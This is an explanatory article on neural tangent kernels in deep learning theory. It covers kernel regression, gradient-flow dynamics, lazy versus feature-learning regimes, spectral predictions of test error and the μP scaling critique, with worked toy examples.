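# Neural tangent kernels and neural path kernels: what they explain about trained networks and what they leave out

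## Kernels, gradients and the questions interpretability asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. The finished network may have billions of parameters and no human-readable description. A neural tangent kernel describes the network by measuring, for any two inputs, how far a small training step on one would move the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). A neural path kernel, which came later, compares two inputs by the routes through the network that are active for both. Researchers have used both kernels to explain how networks learn, and some argue that a network described this way is no longer a black box. To judge that claim, we first need to establish what a kernel is and what needs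 explaining.

### A kernel on three examples

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) defines it by two conditions. Swapping the inputs must not change the score, and for any inputs x₁, …, x_N and any numbers c₁, …, c_N, the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs (i, j) must not be negative. The second condition, positive semi-definiteness, guarantees that the kernel is an inner product. This means that each input x has a list of numbers φ(x), called its feature vector, and k(x, x′) is found by multiplying φ(x) and φ(x′) entry by entry and adding up the results.

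Take a cat, a dog and a car, and describe each by five yes-or-no attributes: fur, purring, barking, wheels, engine. The cat has fur and purrs, the dog has fur and barks, the car has wheels and an engine. Let the kernel count shared attributes. The table of all pairwise scores is the Gram matrix, K:

| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 2 |

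An eigenvector of K is a pattern of values over the three inputs that multiplication by K only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The pattern (1, 1, 0), which gives cat and dog the same value, becomes (3, 3, 0), so its eigenvalue is 3. The pattern (0, 0, 1) has eigenvalue 2. The pattern (1, −1, 0), which gives cat and dog opposite values, has eigenvalue 1. It gets little weight because it separates two animals that are similar under this kernel.

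A kernel machine predicts by comparing an input with its training examples. Its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of similarities, f(x) = b + Σ α_j k(x, x_j), where the weights α_j do not depend on x. Kernel regression chooses those weights by minimising squared error, usually with a penalty that keeps the function small. *Geometric Learning with Positively Decomposable Kernels* (2023) gives the solution without the constant as α = (K + NcI)⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between training examples, y lists the targets, N is the number of examples, c sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix.

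Suppose the targets are 3 for the cat, 0 for the dog and 2 for the car, and there is no penalty. The weights are then 2, −1 and 1. A new input, a furry toy on wheels, shares exactly one attribute with each training example, so the prediction for it is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2.

### How gradient descent moves the outputs

Nothing so far involves a network. The connection appears when one follows the network's outputs during training and leaves the parameters in the background. Write θ for all the parameters, e_j = f(x_j) − y_j for the error on example j, and take half the sum of squared errors as the loss. Gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, known as gradient flow, moves the parameters at the rate

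dθ/dt = −Σ_j e_j ∇f(x_j),

where ∇f(x_j) lists how sensitive the output at x_j is to each parameter. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt = −Σ_j [∇f(x) · ∇f(x_j)] e_j.

The bracket is an inner product of two lists of numbers, so it is a kernel, with the gradients as feature vectors. This is the tangent kernel. Collecting its values on the training examples into a matrix K, and the errors into a vector e, gives

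de/dt = −K e.

The derivation applies to a model of any size and layer structure, provided the model is differentiable in its parameters and trained by gradient flow on squared loss. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) give it for a generic parametric model in their survey, *Neural Tangent Kernel*. For other losses, the slope of the loss replaces the error. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, follow a modified equation.

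A linear model with one weight for each of the five attributes illustrates the equation. Its gradient at an input is the attribute list, so its tangent kernel is the number of attributes two inputs share, and it never changes. The error along each eigenvector therefore decays independently, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. If all the weights start at zero, then at time 1 the error that cat and dog have in common is down to 5 per cent of its starting size, while the error that separates them is still at 37 per cent. The dog's output starts at its target of 0, rises to nearly 0.6 because of training on the cat, and later falls back.

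In a network, the gradients depend on the current parameters, so K generally changes during training. Golikov and colleagues call the kernel of an actual network at a given moment the empirical NTK, or eNTK. "NTK" alone usually means the fixed kernel that Jacot and colleagues obtained in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The equation de/dt = −K e holds at every instant even if K changes, but it then no longer has an easy solution.

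*Neural Tangent Kernels* (Sutherland, 2024) shows that when K is constant and invertible, the network's outputs follow the same path as gradient descent for kernel regression. Training ends at the initial function plus a kernel regression fitted to the initial function's errors. Strictly, this is a kernel machine only if the initial function is zero or constant. When K changes during training, that formula fails, but the network may still fit its data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the loss still falls exponentially as long as the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some positive bound. Explaining why a network fits its training data therefore requires weaker assumptions about K than explaining which function it ends up with.

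### The smallest network with a moving kernel

The network f(x) = abx has one input, one hidden unit with value ax, and one output weight b. The output's derivative is bx with respect to a and ax with respect to b. The tangent kernel for inputs x and x′ is therefore (bx)(bx′) + (ax)(ax′) = (a² + b²)xx′. This is the scalar case of a matrix formula that *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) uses for two-layer linear networks.

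Training the model on one example, x = 1 with target 4, from a = b = 1 raises both weights together until they stop at a = b = 2. The kernel quadruples, from 2xx′ to 8xx′. A calculation that kept the kernel fixed at its starting value would give the correct final slope but the wrong learning speed.

If training starts from a = 100 and b = 0.01 instead, the initial function is still f(x) = x and the final slope is still 4. But b only has to grow from 0.01 to about 0.04, a hardly moves, and a² + b² changes by less than one part in a million. This is called the lazy regime, in which the parameters move so little during training that the tangent kernel stays almost constant.

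*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term and defines lazy training as the case where a model stays close to its linearisation, its straight-line approximation around the initial parameters, throughout training. For squared loss, the paper gives a test that can be applied before training. The size of the initial error times the size of the model's second derivative, divided by the square of the size of its first derivative, should be far below 1. For abx with target slope 4 and starting slope 1, this number is 3/(a² + b²), which is 1.5 from the balanced start and 0.0003 from the lopsided one. Passing the test is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary. The paper's broader point is that lazy training results from scale. Almost any model trains lazily if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor while its initial output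 is kept near zero, and extreme width is one way to get this scaling.

Feature learning is a change during training in what a network's internal units or representations respond to. The hidden unit of abx has a single input, so its response can only grow or shrink, and a clearer example needs a second input. Let f(x) = b(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and train it on the input (1, 0) with target 4 and the input (0, 1) with target 0. Gradient flow starting from b = 1 and w = (0.6, 0.8) ends at b = 2 and w = (2, 0). The hidden unit was initially more sensitive to the second input than to the first, but after training it no longer responds to the second.

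The tangent kernel here is b²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′), and it changes as the unit trains. Its value for (1, 0) with itself rises from 1.36 to 8, while its value for (0, 1) with itself rises only from 1.64 to 4. The kernel now gives more weight to the direction that matters for the task. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the same change in general terms, as an effective kernel evolving towards the target function, and notes that this change can greatly reduce the data needed when the initial kernel suits the task badly.

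The contrast also appears in a somewhat larger network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the output is multiplied by 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the three directions of the network they imitate. When it is multiplied by 30, the weights barely move, but the loss still falls.

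Much of the literature treats lazy training and feature learning as opposites, which is right for very wide networks whose hidden units start at ordinary values but is not true by definition. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, uses scaling arguments to derive that such a wide network stays close to its linearisation exactly when its hidden representations change negligibly. The two-input network is a counterexample to the general claim when it starts from b = 100 and w = (0.006, 0.008), which gives the same initial function as before. Training takes w to about (0.04, 0), so the hidden unit turns just as completely towards the first input, while the kernel stays at almost exactly 10,000(x · x′). Karkada's set-up excludes this case because the hidden values are tiny.

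Simon and colleagues report that researchers still dispute the definition of feature learning, and agree only that hidden activations on a given input must change from their initial values. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) dissents, arguing that one can define meaningful features that evolve during training even in an infinitely wide lazy network. A claim that a network "learns no features" therefore needs to come with a definition of feature learning.

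### Three questions under one word

People who call a network interpretable may be thinking of any of three questions, and the five-attribute model is small enough that we can answer all three.

One question is why training selected this function. The model has five weights and only three examples, so many settings of the weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero gives 1 for fur, 2 for purring, −1 for barking, 1 for wheels and 1 for engine. Setting purring to 3, engine to 2 and everything else to 0 also fits the examples perfectly, but it predicts 0 for the furry toy on wheels, where the first setting predicts 2. Training reaches the first setting because gradient descent from zero, in a linear model, finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights (8 here, against 13). *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) includes this kind of selection among the puzzles that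 one can study in detail in the lazy regime, and Zhao notes that a feature-learning network may select a function differently, depending on how its representation changes.

Another question is which training examples produced a prediction. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines data attribution as giving each training example a score for its influence on an output. A kernel machine's prediction is a sum with one term per training example, and these terms could serve as the scores. But even in an exact kernel machine, they are not the same as the effects of leaving each example out and retraining, which is a long-established measure of influence. The toy's prediction of 2 is the sum of 2 from the cat, −1 from the dog and 1 from the car. The dog's term suggests that removing the dog would raise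 the prediction by 1, but it rises by only 0.5, to 2.5, because refitting also lowers the cat's weight from 2 to 1.5.

The question of mechanism is which internal features and steps compute the output. Mechanistic interpretability addresses this question, and Simon and colleagues describe it as looking inside trained networks for features, circuits and learned algorithms. For the toy model, the answer is that fur adds 1 and wheels add 1. An explanation of this model by examples can be translated into one by attributes, and back, because there are only five attributes and each has a name. A real network's tangent feature vector has an entry for every parameter, and each entry is a sensitivity that corresponds to nothing people have a word for, so similarity scores built from these vectors do not translate back into steps.

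Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Both starting points of abx lead to the same function, learned from the same single example, so the questions about selection and data have the same answers for both. But the hidden unit computes 2x in one network and about 100x in the other. That difference is trivial in a network this small, but two large networks could give the same outputs by different algorithms. Conversely, a complete wiring diagram of a trained network may not show which examples shaped it.

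Zhang and colleagues would put less weight on the separation. They argue that attributing behaviour to input features, to training data or to internal components relies on the same few techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations), and that the three differ mainly in perspective. Shared techniques are a good reason to borrow methods across fields, but a list of influential examples still does not explain a computation. Simon and colleagues, who are trying to build a mathematical theory of training, acknowledge a similar limit in their own project. They expect such a theory to work at too fine a grain to settle by itself what a network's internal features mean.

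## The view that a fixed kernel explains training and generalisation

If a network's tangent kernel stayed the same throughout training, the function that training selects could be written down without training the network. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the kernel stays the same when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. Later researchers used the fixed kernel to predict test error, the average error on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Many of these predictions were accurate, including some for finite networks. This accuracy is the main reason to take the view seriously.

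### The theorem and the trained predictor

Jacot and colleagues study fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each unit divides its summed input by the square root of the number of units feeding it, then applies an activation function. The proof assumes this function is smooth and has bounded first and second derivatives. The depth stays fixed while the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, one after another.

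A finite network's tangent kernel depends on its random starting weights. The first part of the theorem is that, at the start of training, the kernel converges in the infinite-width limit to one that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The second part is that the kernel then stays at this limit for any finite training time, provided that the training signal, summed over that time, remains bounded. Squared loss meets this condition because the error only shrinks during training.

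The smoothness assumption, taken literally, excludes the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for the rest. Jacot and colleagues regard the assumption as a convenience for the proof and use ReLUs in their experiments. Golikov and colleagues describe later proofs that cover a much wider class of networks, including transformers, the architecture behind language models.

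The limiting kernel has an explicit formula, built up layer by layer. Leaving out bias terms, adding a layer changes the kernel from Θ to

Θ_new(x, x′) = Θ(x, x′) S′(x, x′) + S(x, x′).

Here S is the product of a unit's activations at x and x′, averaged over random units, and S′ is the same average for the slopes of the activation function. The term S comes from training the newest layer of weights, and ΘS′ comes from training the layers below it. The lower layers therefore take part in learning, although each of their units changes less as the width grows.

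For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single input number, the kernel is xx′ when x and x′ have the same sign and 0 when they have opposite signs. The output weights and the hidden weights each contribute half of xx′. Training this network on x = 1 does not change its output at x = −1, because no unit is active for both inputs.

With a constant kernel and squared loss, the equation de/dt = −Ke has an exact solution. At training time t, the network's output at any input x is

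f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (y − f_0),

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, and the f_0 in the last bracket lists the network's starting outputs on those inputs. None of the network's weights appear in the formula after the start. As t grows, e^(−Kt) shrinks to zero, which leaves kernel regression on the starting function's errors.

The formula requires K to be invertible. Jacot and colleagues prove this for distinct inputs of equal length, as long as the activation function is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer. The remaining randomness comes from f_0 and averages out over many random starts, so the average trained network is plain kernel regression on the targets. Jacot and colleagues also trained networks of width 50 and 1,000 on four points of a circle, with ten random starts each, to check how individual networks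 scatter around that average. The spread was close to the theoretical value even at width 50.

### Why the kernel freezes

A network simple enough to solve by hand shows why the kernel stays constant. Let

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢx,

where hidden unit i has input weight aᵢ and output weight bᵢ, and every weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. The output is a straight line with slope s = (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢ, which starts at a random value s₀ of typical size 1. The tangent kernel is (1/n) Σ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²) xx′, which starts at exactly 2xx′.

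Suppose the slope has to rise by 1. Gradient descent pushes each aᵢ towards the sign of bᵢ and each bᵢ towards the sign of aᵢ. Moving one weight by 1/(2√n) adds 1/(2n) to the slope, so moving all 2n weights by that amount adds 1. With n = 10,000, each weight moves by 0.005, or half a per cent of its size.

These small moves add up in the output because they all push the slope the same way. In the kernel they mostly cancel. A weight grows if it has the same sign as its partner and shrinks if it has the opposite sign, and about half of the units are of each kind. Under gradient flow, the kernel is exactly

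2√(1 + (s² − s₀²)/n) xx′.

In a network with a single hidden unit, increasing the slope from 1 to 4 changes the kernel from 2xx′ to 8xx′, the quadrupling found earlier for abx. With 10,000 units, the same increase in slope changes the kernel only from 2xx′ to 2.0015xx′.

Golikov and colleagues derive the same rate for deeper networks with smooth activation functions, with the kernel changing in proportion to 1/n. Their derivation relies on a conjecture proved only in some cases.

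Width alone does not keep the kernel fixed. Practitioners normally omit the factor 1/√n in front of the sum and start the output weights small instead. Golikov and colleagues show that if every layer then has the same learning rate, the output weights move by more than their starting size and the kernel keeps changing, however wide the network is. Including the factor, as the theorem does, is equivalent to reducing each layer's learning rate in proportion to its width.

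The kernel's behaviour also depends on how deep a network is relative to its width. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, let the depth and width of a ReLU network grow together. If the starting weights are so large that gradients grow from layer to layer, the kernel at the start of training no longer settles to a fixed value. For a network a tenth as deep as it is wide, their formula implies that the standard deviation of an input's kernel value with itself, across random starts, is 67 per cent of the mean. For a network half as deep as it is wide, it is 2.4 times the mean. The kernel becomes predictable and can stay constant in training only when the starting weights are small enough for gradients to shrink with depth. The original theorem is therefore a guide to networks that are much wider than they are deep.

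### Simple patterns first

With a fixed kernel, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as exp(−λt), as in the five-attribute model. A pattern with an eigenvalue one hundredth the size therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn.

Large eigenvalues usually belong to simple patterns. In a small example, four inputs are spaced evenly around a circle, and the kernel is 1 for an input with itself, 0.6 for neighbours and 0.3 for opposite inputs. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.5. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which divides the circle into two halves, has eigenvalue 0.7. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.1, so it takes 25 times as long to learn as the constant one. This happens because a training step on one input also moves the outputs for its neighbours in the same direction, which speeds up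 learning if the neighbours need similar outputs and slows it if they need opposite ones.

Jacot and colleagues tested the prediction on 512 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector is almost constant, so a network should correct the overall level of its output about 42 times as fast as it learns the second eigenvector. They gave networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a target that differed from the starting function only along the second eigenvector. The network's function should move to this target in a straight line, with the error decaying at the rate 0.00108. Wider networks followed both predictions more closely. The narrower networks learned faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training.

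These unequal speeds also give a reason to stop training early. Patterns with small eigenvalues tend to contain more of the noise in the data, and if training stops in time, the network will have learned the main patterns without fitting much of that noise.

### Predicting the error on new inputs

How fast a network learns its training data does not determine how well it does on other inputs. To predict that, researchers use eigenfunctions, which extend eigenvectors from the training examples to the whole distribution of inputs. Any target function is a sum of eigenfunctions, each with its own coefficient. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) uses this decomposition to predict average test error from the kernel's eigenvalues, the target's coefficients and the number of training examples. It derives the result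 both by following the effect of adding one example at a time and by using a method from the physics of disordered materials.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put the formula in a simpler form. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalue of eigenfunction i, vᵢ the target's coefficient on it, n the number of examples and δ the strength of the penalty. First find the number κ that solves

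n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

The "learnability" of eigenfunction i is then Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). It runs from 0, where the model learns nothing of that function, to 1, where it learns it completely. The predicted test error is

n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) × [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + noise].

Suppose a kernel has ten eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.01, with no penalty and no noise. With 100 examples, κ is 0.1, so each of the ten has a learnability of 0.91 and each of the thousand has 0.09. The predicted error is 1 per cent of the target's mean square if the target consists entirely of the first kind, and 99 per cent if it consists entirely of the second. The kernel and the number of examples are the same, so the difference comes only from how well the target matches the kernel.

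The learnabilities in this example add up to 100, the number of training examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that without a penalty the total always equals the number of training examples, n, for any kernel and any complete set of orthogonal functions. A kernel with higher learnability for some functions must therefore have lower learnability for others. They checked the total on ten points of a circle, using each of the kernel's ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The predicted total was n, and the measured total was exactly n for kernel regression and approximately n for wide networks.

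Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, tested the error formula on real images from MNIST. They used the tangent kernel of a two-layer network to tell 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two pairs of digits, but more of the target for 0s and 1s lay in the leading eigenfunctions. The formula therefore predicted that telling 0s from 1s would need fewer examples, and the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves for both tasks.

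The formula also works for some finite networks. Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial problems and on pairs of image classes, and the measured errors agreed well with the predictions. When they repeated one of the experiments with narrower networks, the agreement remained good down to a width of 20.

Canatar and Pehlevan give a simpler rule for rough estimates in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. If the eigenvalues fall steeply, about 1/λ examples are enough to learn the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of at least λ. The remaining error is the share of the target that lies in eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. Bordelon and colleagues find that learning proceeds in similar stages when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where patterns of degree k take on the order of dᵏ examples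 to learn. With 100 dimensions, that means roughly a hundred examples for linear patterns, ten thousand for quadratic ones and a million for cubic ones.

### Puzzles the theory resolves

The formula helps explain why neural networks often predict well even though they have far more parameters than training examples and fit even the noise in their data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* shows the same behaviour in an ordinary curve fit with more polynomial terms than data points. Gradient descent from zero fits the data mainly with low-degree terms and uses the high-degree ones sparingly, to fit what remains. The noise is spread across many small corrections that do little harm to predictions between the data points. In the lazy regime, the kernel's eigenvalues similarly determine which functions the network mainly uses to fit the data.

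Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks stopped after the same number of training steps reach similar test errors on large and small datasets, unless they have already fitted the smaller dataset completely. Simon, Dickens and colleagues explain this by treating limited training time as a penalty, with δ equal to n divided by the training time. Early in training, κ depends on the training time, so extra data make little difference, while later it depends on the dataset, so extra training makes little difference. They found that the curves for a convolutional network trained on photographs had the same shape as those for kernel regression on MNIST.

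The theory also predicts failures. In the example with 1,010 eigenfunctions, if the target is made of the thousand weak ones, the predicted error after ten examples is 116 per cent, which is worse than always answering zero. This happens because the model fits the examples partly with the functions it learns easily, which are not in the target.

Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, is a more extreme case. Simon, Dickens and colleagues derive a lower bound on the examples required by any kernel that depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, a class that includes the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. For 31 bits, even reducing the error to a quarter of its starting value takes more than 500 million examples.

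The derivations of the error formula are not rigorous, because they assume that the kernel's features behave like independent Gaussian variables. The formula also requires the kernel's eigenfunctions on the data and the target's coefficients. Anyone who has these already knows a great deal about the problem, so the formula is more useful for explaining why a task is easy or hard than for predicting results on an unfamiliar one.

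### From image kernels to data statistics

A more direct test of the view is to use the infinite-width kernel as a classifier and compare its accuracy with a network's. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019) derived the exact kernel for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The kernel classified about 77 per cent of the test images correctly, and the corresponding finite networks scored 5 to 6 percentage points higher.

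At the time this was a strong result for a kernel method, and it suggested that the fixed kernel accounts for much of what such a network achieves. But similar accuracy does not prove that two models compute similar functions. The usual explanation for the gap in accuracy is that a fixed kernel cannot learn features. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) treat this as the main conceptual limit of the theory.

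Computing time is another obstacle. Golikov and colleagues note that the direct calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so it is practical for about 10,000 examples but needs heavy optimisation at 100,000.

Recent work has focused on using simple measurements of the data to predict how kernels learn, so that the error formula needs less prior knowledge. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) approximate the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of kernels that depend only on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them. The approximate eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, in the directions in which the data vary most. Each polynomial's approximate eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the directions it uses, times a factor that depends on its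 degree and the kernel.

Suppose the kernel is Gaussian, exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²), with σ² = 10, and the data's two strongest directions have variances 0.5 and 0.1. Up to a common factor, the eigenvalue is 0.5/10 = 0.05 for a pattern that is linear in the first direction and (0.5 × 0.1)/100 = 0.0005 for the product of the two directions. The product therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn under a fixed kernel.

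Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. They then combined it with the existing error formula to predict learning curves, which show test error against the number of examples, on three image collections including ImageNet. The method required only the data's covariances and a polynomial decomposition of the target, estimated from labelled examples, and avoided building the large table of similarities between training examples. The predictions matched the measured errors well. The approximation works better on complex photographs than on MNIST digits or simple tables of data, whose distributions are further from Gaussian.

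In the same paper, Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks, which do learn features, on one polynomial at a time and measured how long each took to learn. The networks learned polynomials with larger kernel eigenvalues λ faster, as a fixed kernel predicts, but training time grew only as 1/√λ rather than 1/λ. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, where a fixed kernel predicts 100 times.

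*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) applies the theory to in-context learning, an ability usually associated with language models. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. In one experiment, each input contains seven example pairs (x, y) and an eighth x whose y the model has to predict. A hidden list of five numbers, β, determines how y depends on x, and the training data contain only 16 different values of β.

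A model can do this task well in two ways. It can memorise the 16 versions of β used in training and find which ones fit the examples, or it can generalise by fitting a line to the seven pairs, which works for any β. Memorising gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so it is puzzling that models ever learn to generalise.

Turnbull and Simon find that, as the number of training examples grows, a fixed kernel learns the generalising strategy before the memorising one. With few examples, it learns the average of the 16 tasks. With more, it learns polynomials of degree three in the input, including the new x multiplied by the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, which is roughly equivalent to fitting a line. With more still, it learns higher-degree terms that move its answers towards the nearest of the 16 tasks. The error on unfamiliar tasks therefore falls and later rises. The measured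 errors agreed closely with the predicted ones up to 50,000 examples, the most Turnbull and Simon could test. They extended the predicted curves to a trillion examples.

Other researchers had seen in-context learning appear and then fade in transformers, and most had explained this as competition between two circuits. The same effect occurs with a fixed kernel, which has no circuits, so it does not require that competition. Competing circuits may still cause it in transformers.

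The kernel theory also led to a new prediction that if memorising in transformers depends on the high-degree terms, it should depend on the finer statistics of the training tasks, beyond their average and spread. Turnbull and Simon removed these finer statistics while keeping the number of tasks the same, and their transformers took substantially longer to start memorising. They accept that feature learning still matters because it lets a model acquire the same ability with fewer resources.

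## The view that a fixed kernel leaves out learned features

An image network might contain a hidden unit that responds to cars and little else. Training cannot create such a unit in an infinitely wide network whose tangent kernel is fixed. Critics consider this a serious omission because they believe that features learned during training account for much of the success of trained networks. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call the omission a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of networks in practice.

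### Outputs change while units do not

A wide network spreads its learning over many units, so each unit changes little. In the 10,000-unit network solved by hand earlier, the slope of the output rose by 1 while each weight moved by half a per cent. Yang and Hu show that under this scaling each hidden unit's response changes by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the width. In the infinite-width limit the response does not change at all, so a unit that detects cars after training must already have detected them when its weights were random.

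A very wide random network contains many different units, and a few might resemble car detectors by chance. But such matches become extremely rare for complicated features, and training with a fixed kernel cannot turn the units that come close into better detectors.

The objection that a fixed kernel leaves out learned features is older than the tangent kernel. Radford Neal first proved that a random network with one very wide hidden layer behaves like a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, determined by a kernel. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, recall that Neal found this limit "disappointing" because the hidden units in it do not represent hidden features.

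Pleiss and Cunningham studied how width affects a model that is already flexible enough. They used deep Gaussian processes because the layers of these models can represent any function at any width. A narrow model's predictions average over many possible kernels, weighted by how well each suits the data. As the width grows, these kernels converge to a single kernel that does not depend on the data. When the target was a step, a model of width 1 fitted the jump, but the infinitely wide model blurred it because its kernel imposes the same smoothness everywhere.

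They found a similar pattern in ordinary networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Test performance peaked at 16 or fewer hidden units on small datasets and at about 500 on CIFAR-10, then declined. The decline may not appear without the penalty, so these results do not show that extra width harms networks in general.

### Little carries over to a new task

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one task for another, usually one with less data. A common method keeps the hidden layers fixed and trains a new output layer. The new layer's predictions depend on the hidden layers only through the inner products between the activations for different inputs. Yang and Hu prove that training does not change these inner products in the NTK limit, so training on the first task has no effect on the results for the second. Training on the first task also gives no benefit when the whole network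 is retrained on the second, if the old output layer has been discarded.

If the old output layer stays in place, a model with a fixed kernel carries over a little from the first task to the second. Training on the second task starts from the function learned on the first and adds a kernel regression on its errors. Suppose both tasks depend on one eigenfunction, which roughly corresponds to the presence of eyes in a picture, and the model has learned to give it a weight of 1. If the correct weight for the second task is also 1, the model has nothing left to learn. If the correct weight is −1, the model starts at a distance of 2 from its target, while an untrained model would start at a distance of 1. After the same number of examples, its squared error is four times the untrained model's. A reusable eye detector would have helped in both cases.

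One objection to this argument is that a feature need not be a single unit. Interpretability researchers often find that the meaningful quantities are weighted combinations of many units, and a combination can change even if each unit barely does. In the 10,000-unit network, how much a combination changes depends on its weights. One combination is the sum of the hidden activations for an input x, with the starting output weights as signs, divided by 100. It has a typical starting size of x and changes by 0.5x as the slope rises by 1. With random signs, the typical starting size is the same, but the combination changes by only about 0.005x.

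Critics concede that some combinations of activations change appreciably, and that "nothing transfers" is therefore too strong. But the combination that changes here is nearly the network's output, read one layer early. It contains the answer to the old task and provides no new way to describe inputs. It is also a tiny part of the hidden layer's activity, since the full list of activations has length 100x. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the combinations that vary most, depends on the same inner products that Yang and Hu proved constant, so in the limit it would describe the inputs identically before and after training.

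A better reason to doubt this view is that fixed kernels perform quite well. The infinite-width kernel came close to a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, so learned features may contribute little to that task. Critics of the kernel account reply that the tasks on which kernels do well are fairly easy, and they expect the gap between kernels and networks to widen on harder tasks.

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, attribute even the small gap to changes in the kernel. They derive a chain of equations in which the tangent kernel's rate of change depends on a similarity score for three inputs, whose rate of change depends on a score for four, and so on. From this they prove that the kernel of a fully connected network with smooth activations and width n changes at a rate of at most about 1/n. Their explanation is plausible, but it has the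 awkward implication that widening a network should gradually remove its advantage over a fixed kernel, because the kernel changes less as width grows.

### Another way to make a network infinitely wide

Yang and Hu avoid that consequence by showing that the loss of features comes from a choice of scaling, and not from width as such. The hand-solved network had the output (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢx. Replace 1/√n with 1/n, and multiply the learning rate by n so that training does not slow down. The starting slope is now close to zero, because the random terms nearly cancel and the division is larger. Each unit also contributes less to the output, so it has to change more. Under gradient flow, the kernel becomes

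2√(1 + s²) xx′,

where s is the current slope. The width no longer appears in the formula. Raising the slope from 0 to 1 changes the kernel from 2xx′ to 2.83xx′ at any large width. The weights of units whose aᵢ and bᵢ started with the same sign grow by 55 per cent, and the other weights shrink by 36 per cent.

Deeper networks need a different scaling factor for each layer. Yang and Hu call their choice of factors the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, because it lets every layer change as much as possible without making the activations or outputs grow with width. Under the default scaling in common software, a very wide network's output blows up after one training step unless the learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. With the learning rate reduced this way, the features stop changing. This result concerns only the infinite-width limit, so finite networks with the default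 scaling can still learn features.

These scalings belong to a family that sets each layer's multiplier, the size of its starting weights and the learning rate as powers of the width n. Yang and Hu exclude scalings that make the network's values grow without bound or leave its function unchanged by training. For each of the rest, they calculate a number r such that the activations in the last hidden layer change in proportion to n⁻ʳ. The network learns features if r is 0, as in μP, and follows a fixed kernel if r is positive, as in the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used (r = ½), so no remaining scaling does both.

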